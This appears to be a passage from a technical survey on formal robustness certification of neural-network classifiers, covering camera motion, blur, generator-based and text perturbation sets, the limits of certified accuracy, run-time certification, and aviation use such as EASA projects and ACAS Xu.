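When a camera moves, nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones. The MetaRoom benchmark in the verification competition covers this case for indoor scenes. According to Ladner and colleagues, its images are projections of a dense three-dimensional point cloud of a room from slightly different camera positions. The network assigns each 32 × 56 pixel colour image to one of 20 classes.

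For each property, the designers take a small camera translation along one axis or a small rotation about another, find the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and give the verifier only the resulting box. Any existing tool can therefore attempt the benchmark, but the boxes have the same weakness as those for rotated digits. This may be why the benchmark uses camera movements that Ladner and colleagues call "tiny". A certificate also depends on how closely the point cloud reproduces what a real camera would record.

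Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, avoid the point cloud by assuming that the scene is flat, as a road sign or a runway nearly is. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that gives each pixel's position in the first view from its position in the second. Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. Then a pixel h columns to the right of the image centre gets its value from the column at

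f · (f sin ψ + h cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − h sin ψ),

also counted from the centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and ψ = 1°, a pixel at the centre takes its value from 17.5 columns away and a pixel at h = 500 from 22 columns away. The division produces this stretching, which no rotation, scaling or shear of the flat image can reproduce.

With this formula, Durand and colleagues can bound each pixel's value by linear functions of the camera's position and angle, as DeepG and PWL do for simpler transformations. The pixel value could jump where the formula's denominator reaches zero, which would invalidate the error bound between samples, so the division needs extra care. They report bounds up to 7 percent tighter than PWL's and running times up to 89 percent shorter. They also found systematic weaknesses to camera motion in networks from the verification competition and in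 a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible.

The guarantee assumes that the lens is known, the scene is flat and nothing hides part of the scene as the camera moves. If the camera only rotates, the scene doesn't have to be flat.

Statistical methods can handle larger camera movements. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), which is about robots that act on camera images, varies a camera's position by up to 1 millimetre along each axis and its orientation by up to 1° about each axis. It samples these offsets at random, so its guarantee is probabilistic and depends on future offsets following the same distribution.

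### Blur and other convolutions

Some realistic changes, such as blurring, are much easier to describe than rotation. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the table of weights is called a kernel. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) control the strength of the blur with a single number z from 0 to 1. The kernel leaves the image unchanged at z = 0 and applies the full blur at z = 1, and every weight changes linearly with z in between.

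For camera shake along a diagonal, the full 3 × 3 kernel gives a weight of 1/3 to the pixel itself and to its two neighbours on that diagonal. At strength z, the weights are 1 − 2z/3 for the pixel and z/3 for each neighbour. A pixel of brightness 0.2 between neighbours of 0.8 and 0.5 then becomes

0.2(1 − 2z/3) + (0.8 + 0.5)z/3 = 0.2 + 0.3z.

Every pixel is an affine function of z, so the blurred images form a straight line segment. One extra affine layer in front of the network represents the whole set exactly, without sampling or correction. Because z is the new network's only input, the verifier can also split the range of z very effectively.

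An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed lets each pixel take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood. This covers every kernel of the given size with non-negative weights that add up to 1, but these ranges are so loose that the method certified at most 30 percent of images on small networks. It certified nothing on Brückner and Lomuscio's networks, where their own method certified most properties with small kernels and weak blur, and some with large kernels and strong blur.

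The narrow set also limits what the certificate covers. For a large kernel, z = 0.5 mixes the sharp image with the fully blurred one, which isn't necessarily what a shorter camera shake would produce. The certificate covers only the chosen direction of shake, so each other direction needs its own proof. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* describes VeriDou, a system that certifies against wider families of kernels combined with independent pixel changes. In tests on 14,340 problems, it found many more counterexamples on networks that had seemed highly robust under the narrower definitions.

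The same approach extends beyond images. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* presents VeriS, which rewrites structured changes as standard network operations so existing verifiers can handle them. On 5,508 problems from image, audio and healthcare applications, VeriS proved 78 percent of the properties.

### Perturbation sets produced by another network

Many changes have no known formula that a verifier can use. One solution is to train a second network g that turns a few parameters p into an image. The verifier attaches g to the front of the classifier f and certifies the combined network f(g(p)) for all p in a box. Both parts consist of ordinary layers, so the usual analysis applies.

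*veriFIRE* (2026), a case study on a wildfire detection system, does this for sensor blur. The sensor's manufacturer has an exact blur model, but it contains nonlinear operations that current verifiers don't support, so the team trained a network to imitate it using four parameters: the target's horizontal offset and vertical offset, the spread of the blur and the target's intensity.

The proof covers only the images that g produces. *veriFIRE* argues that g's error is negligible compared with the sensor's own noise, which is plausible for a smooth function of four parameters with unlimited training data. But a small error on sampled parameters doesn't bound the error for all parameters. If someone could prove that g's error never exceeds η at any pixel, the verifier could add an L∞ ball of radius η to g's output, and the certificate would cover the exact blur model too.

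Researchers have also used generative models, which learn from photographs how to produce new images, to certify changes such as a different pose or facial expression. These changes have no exact model to compare g with. The certificate covers only the variation the generator has learned, so it excludes realistic images that the generator can't produce, even if a person would consider the change small.

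### Text

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly darker, so verifiers usually work with sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from a sentence, with the aim of placing sentences with similar meanings close together. The verifier certifies the classifier on a box of embeddings around a sentence, or around several paraphrases of it.

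No sentence maps to almost any of the points in such a box. If two paraphrases have embeddings of 30 numbers each that differ in every position, the smallest box around them has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and the paraphrases occupy only two. The box also contains infinitely many points besides its corners. A verifier can therefore find a point that the classifier mislabels but that no user could produce by typing.

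The box can also contain the embedding of a sentence with the opposite meaning, for instance because the sentence differs only by the word "not". A certificate would then guarantee the wrong label for that sentence. A paraphrase may have an embedding outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply. Running the encoder on a list of paraphrases shows which ones are inside, but anyone with such a list can also run the classifier on each sentence directly. The box adds a guarantee only for sentences that aren't on the list, and whether it covers those depends on how well the encoder groups sentences by meaning.

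## What a certificate does not cover in practice

Even if the verifier is sound, its bounds cover the deployed program's rounding, and the perturbation set is exactly the one the user asked for, the certificate is a theorem about one network and one set of inputs. Someone who wants to use the network also needs to know how it will perform on untested inputs and whether the changes it will encounter in use lie inside that set.

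### From test images to new inputs

Certified accuracy is measured on a fixed set of test images, and each proof covers only the ball around one of them. A new photograph almost never falls inside any of these balls. At ε = 8/255, it would have to match a test image to within about 3 percent of the brightness range at every pixel. For new inputs, certified accuracy is therefore a statistical estimate.

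*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) shows that certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on a network's accuracy under attack. If inputs are drawn at random from some source and an attacker changes each one in any way within its ball, the network's accuracy on the changed inputs is at least its certified accuracy on the whole source. The theorem assumes that no change within a ball alters the correct label, which matters when the balls are large.

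Nobody can measure certified accuracy on the whole source, but Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a random sample is likely to be off. With 95 percent confidence, the true value is at least

measured value − √(ln 20 / 2n)

for a test on n images. The correction is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images, 3.9 for 1,000 and 12.2 for 100. PRIMA certified 775 of 1,000 images for the MNIST ConvBig network at ε = 0.3. If those images are a random sample, the certified accuracy on all such digits is at least 73.6 percent.

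The calculation is valid only if the new inputs come from the same source as the test images and nobody used the test images to tune the network. It gives no guarantee for inputs from a different scanner or a different group of writers.

Certified accuracy could change a lot if the images came from a different source, because failures are concentrated on certain images. Mao and colleagues compared six networks, each trained for certification by a different method. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, 452 of the 10,000 test images had no certificate on any of the six. If the networks failed independently, there would be almost no such images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, there were 5,206, compared with 766 expected if failures were independent. Some images seem to be hard for every method, so certified accuracy would be lower on a source with more of them, whichever method was used.

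### Certifying each input as it arrives

A system can also run the certifier on every input it receives during use. If the proof succeeds, the system returns the network's label. Otherwise it abstains, for example by passing the input to a person.

Mangal and colleagues prove that if an attacked input can be certified, the attack has not changed the network's label. Suppose an attacker has changed an original input x to x', by at most ε at each position. A certificate around x' covers every input within ε of x', including x, so the network gives x and x' the same label.

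A certified label may still be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. On a test set, ERAN can first check the network's label against the correct one, but in use nobody knows the correct label.

Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input. The correct label is A below 0.5 and B above it, but the network switches from A to B at 0, so it mislabels inputs between 0 and 0.5. ERAN certifies robustness at ε = 0.1.

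- An unaltered input at 0.3 gets the label B and a valid certificate, although the correct label is A.
- An attacker who can move an input by 0.1 takes one from −0.15 to −0.05. The label is still A, but the proof fails and the system abstains.
- An attacker who can move the same input by 0.3 reaches 0.15, where the network's label is wrong and the certificate is valid.

The last case doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the attacker stays within ε. In the case before it, an attacker who can't change the answer may still make the system useless by forcing it to abstain, a weakness that Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. All its outputs can be certified as robust, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10 percent of the time.

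Certificates can help an attacker, who can skip every input inside the certified radius and search further out. One proposed safeguard is to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Run-time certification has to be fast. Mangal and colleagues consider linear relaxations too slow for it and recommend Lipschitz bounds, which a program can compute once in advance. Their view of linear relaxations seems too pessimistic for small networks, since GPUPoly took only about 9 milliseconds per image on a network with 3,010 neurons. The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler and colleagues, 2025) computes its Lipschitz bounds in advance and then checks each output as it arrives.

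An attacker may also choose inputs to exploit bugs in the certifier. Tobler and colleagues found that an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues accepted any output in which all the class scores were equal. Such a tie should never be certified, and an ordinary test set would hardly ever produce one. But an attacker who knows the weights can search for an input whose scores are all zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the certifier accepted them at every ε.

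For networks too large for bound propagation, the usual alternative is randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the label that the network chooses most often. If this label has a probability of at least p under the noise, and every other label has at most q, the returned label stays the same within a Euclidean distance of (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works with almost any architecture. However, p and q are estimated from samples, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. It is also weaker for L∞ balls. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 2.9/255. Mao and colleagues compared their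 results with those of a recent smoothing method. At ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was 52.0 percent for the best smoothed classifier and 64.4 percent for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, it was 14.6 percent for smoothing and 35.4 percent for MTL-IBP.

### Everyday changes that leave the ball

For photographs, researchers usually certify at an ε of at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. Brightening every pixel by 10 steps, or 4 percent of the scale, takes the image out of the certified ball. Lowering the contrast by 10 percent does too, because it moves a white pixel about 13 steps towards mid-grey.

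Shifting an image sideways by one pixel gives each pixel its neighbour's old value. The shifted image stays in the ball only if no two side-by-side pixels differ by more than 8 steps. Even a uniform gradient from black to white across the 32-pixel width of a CIFAR-10 image rises by 8.2 steps per pixel. At an edge where the brightness jumps by 150 steps, a shift of a twentieth of a pixel changes pixel values by nearly the 8 steps allowed.

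Input sets built for shifts and rotations solve this problem for those changes, but weather, dirt and worn sensors are harder to describe with a formula. Kwiatkowska and Zhang list perturbations that reflect lighting and object movement among the open challenges for certification.

A network trained for certification might still do better under such changes, even without a proof. The standard way to test this is to corrupt a test set artificially. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to photographs, each at five levels of severity. The later version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), reports that AlexNet, an early image classifier, has an error rate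 of 43.5 percent on clean images. Averaged over the five levels, the error rate rises to 56.5 percent with changed brightness, 81.9 percent in fog and 88.6 percent with Gaussian noise.

Mao and colleagues ran their certification-trained networks on similar test sets made from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with corruptions that none of the networks had seen in training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training helped with blur, noise and pixelation but hurt with changes in brightness and contrast, and both effects were often large. Training against attacks gave a broadly similar pattern, though it did better than certified training on digits with a stripe and worse on digits reduced to their outlines.

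Their explanation is that both kinds of training make a network stable close to the original images. Noise and blur mostly change each pixel a little, whereas a change in brightness shifts all the pixels in the same direction and moves the image far from the original. This fits the data, though nobody has tested it separately. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) makes a similar distinction. It trains a generative model on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to get more realistic perturbation sets, and it leaves out the three types of noise because they closely resemble changes that a norm ball already covers.

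The improvements may also be smaller than they look, because Mao and colleagues measure accuracy on corrupted images as a share of accuracy on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, clean accuracy is 54.3 percent for MTL-IBP and 91.3 percent for ordinary training. If fog left the MTL-IBP network with 90 percent of its clean accuracy and the ordinary network with only 60 percent, the ordinary network would still classify more images correctly (54.8 percent versus 48.9 percent). This hardly matters on MNIST, where all the networks have a clean accuracy of at least 98 percent.

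Mao and colleagues also found no strong correlation between how networks ranked on certified accuracy and how they ranked on robustness to corruptions, so certified accuracy is a poor guide for someone who mainly cares about bad weather.

Other evidence is just as mixed. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that a network trained against attacks, without certification, was about as accurate on common corruptions as an unmodified one. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a study of text classifiers in which networks trained with interval bounds to withstand word substitutions were not robust to changes in syntax and meaning. The 2018 benchmark paper warns that results on 32 × 32 pixel images don't predict how networks perform on larger corrupted images. Nearly all the results for certified networks come from images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels.

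The certified radius also tends to shrink when the certifier starts from an image that is already corrupted. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) measured this on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with randomized smoothing. For networks trained with plain Gaussian noise, the average certified radius fell from 0.392 at the mildest level of corruption to 0.298 at the most severe, and accuracy fell from 68.6 to 59.6 percent.

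### When the ball is too large

Certifying at a larger ε is not a complete solution to these problems, because a large ball may contain images whose correct label is different, and a network that is robust on that ball must misclassify them.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the ball of radius ε = 0.5 around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5. A network can give that picture only one label, so it can't be robust around both a 3 and an 8. The problem starts at smaller values of ε. At ε = 0.4, a perturbation can dim part of a white stroke to 0.6 and raise the black background to 0.4. That part of the stroke then differs from the background by only 0.2, while the untouched strokes differ by 0.6, and a person may read the faint part as a smudge.

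Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their program takes a test image and finds the most similar training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts to align them. It then changes the test image towards the other digit as far as ε allows. The program made 100 such images at each ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

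Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and original digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw the image agreed on a digit other than the original.

| ε | Altered by | People saw a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

They gave the images for ε = 0.4 to a network from 2019 with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at that radius. On the 100 images from the program, the network kept the original label 96 percent of the time and agreed with the people on 63 percent. A network that ignored the alterations would agree with them about as often, since people had changed their answer on 37 of the 100. On the handmade images, the network agreed with them 12 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

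The proof behind the 87 percent is correct. It guarantees that the network assigns the original label to every image in the ball, but that label is wrong for some of those images. This violates the assumption in the theorem by Mangal and colleagues, so 87 percent isn't a lower bound on the network's accuracy under attack.

An ordinary network agreed with people more often on these images than the robust networks did. On the program's successful alterations at ε = 0.4, it agreed 51 percent of the time. A network that first turns each image pure black and white to withstand L∞ changes agreed 8 percent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against attacks of different sizes, and the larger the attacks, the less often the network agreed with people.

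A network can learn to ignore such visible changes and still do well on the MNIST test set because the digits are nearly pure black and white. A network that uses only whether each pixel is above 0.5 loses almost no accuracy on the original images, and changing a black or white pixel by 0.4 never moves it across that threshold. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but the networks trained at large ε still did worse than the ordinary network.

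A better distance measure than L∞ would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. If a measure always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one could classify any new image by finding the nearest labelled example, without a neural network.

So far this is mainly a problem for MNIST, where researchers certify at ε = 0.3 or 0.4. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. That is about three times the largest ε in common use, but two other research groups had already tried to train networks to be robust at 32/255.

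### The network and the system around it

A certificate usually starts at the network's input, but the image has often gone through several processing steps before it gets there. Suppose a camera's software sharpens each picture by multiplying every pixel by 5 and subtracting its four neighbours. If sensor noise changes each pixel by up to 1/255, a sharpened pixel can change by up to 9/255. A certificate for the network at 8/255 then doesn't cover sensor noise of even one brightness step. A verifier could include this filter as an extra affine layer, but automatic exposure, compression and a dirty lens are much harder to model.

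Aviation regulators approve whole systems, so people in the industry have thought about this more carefully than those in most others. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint report on formal methods for machine learning. They tried the methods on a network that estimates how long the mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so a wrong answer doesn't directly affect a flight.

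The project used formal methods, along with statistical techniques, to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It concluded that the methods could help meet some of EASA's objectives for machine learning, but the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. The report doesn't recommend any particular tool. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmarks for the 2025 verification competition include a Collins network for the same kind of estimate.

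"Robustness" has a wider meaning in this setting. In slides about the project, Cofer (2023) asks how the system responds to inputs near the edge of its operational design domain, the range of conditions it was built for. He compares this with the abnormal inputs that engineers already use to test aviation software. Certifying a small ball around a typical input, well inside that range, doesn't show how the system responds near the edge.

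EASA also looks at more than robustness. Its W-shaped development process for machine learning includes the implementation of the network and a safety assessment of the whole system, as AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* reports. A later EASA research project, MLEAP, investigated robustness, how well the data represent real conditions, and how well a model generalises. EASA says the results will support its rulemaking on AI.

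### Where the set can match the requirement

MLEAP also chose drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases, according to EASA. The ACAS Xu networks, long used as a benchmark for verifiers, avoid several of the problems above. Their five inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, not pixels. An engineer can therefore write the requirement directly as a range of inputs, such as every situation with a distant and much slower intruder. The certificate then covers every input in that range, whether or not anyone has recorded one like it.

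With five inputs, a verifier can even cover the whole range of operation. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which it can check one by one. A box also describes measurement error naturally. If the manufacturer guarantees that a sensor's distance and speed readings are accurate to within fixed limits, the box with those limits around a reading contains the true values.

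Even here, the proof covers one decision at a time. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move after each decision and on what the network advises next. Kaulen and colleagues distinguish this closed-loop problem from the open-loop problem in the competition. CORA and NNV can analyse both, but a closed-loop proof also needs a model of how the aircraft move.

For images, defenders of certification make a more modest claim. Mangal and colleagues regard robustness to small L∞ changes as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails on changes nobody can see is hardly fit for a security-critical job. They also argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". One could use a second network to test whether two images look alike, but an attacker could try to fool both networks at once. Many methods for other changes, such as rotations, build on the mathematics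 used for L∞ changes.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections. Their criticism is about how certificates are presented, and people can address it by always stating the perturbation set and the radius. Within that radius, a sound certificate still rules out every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.
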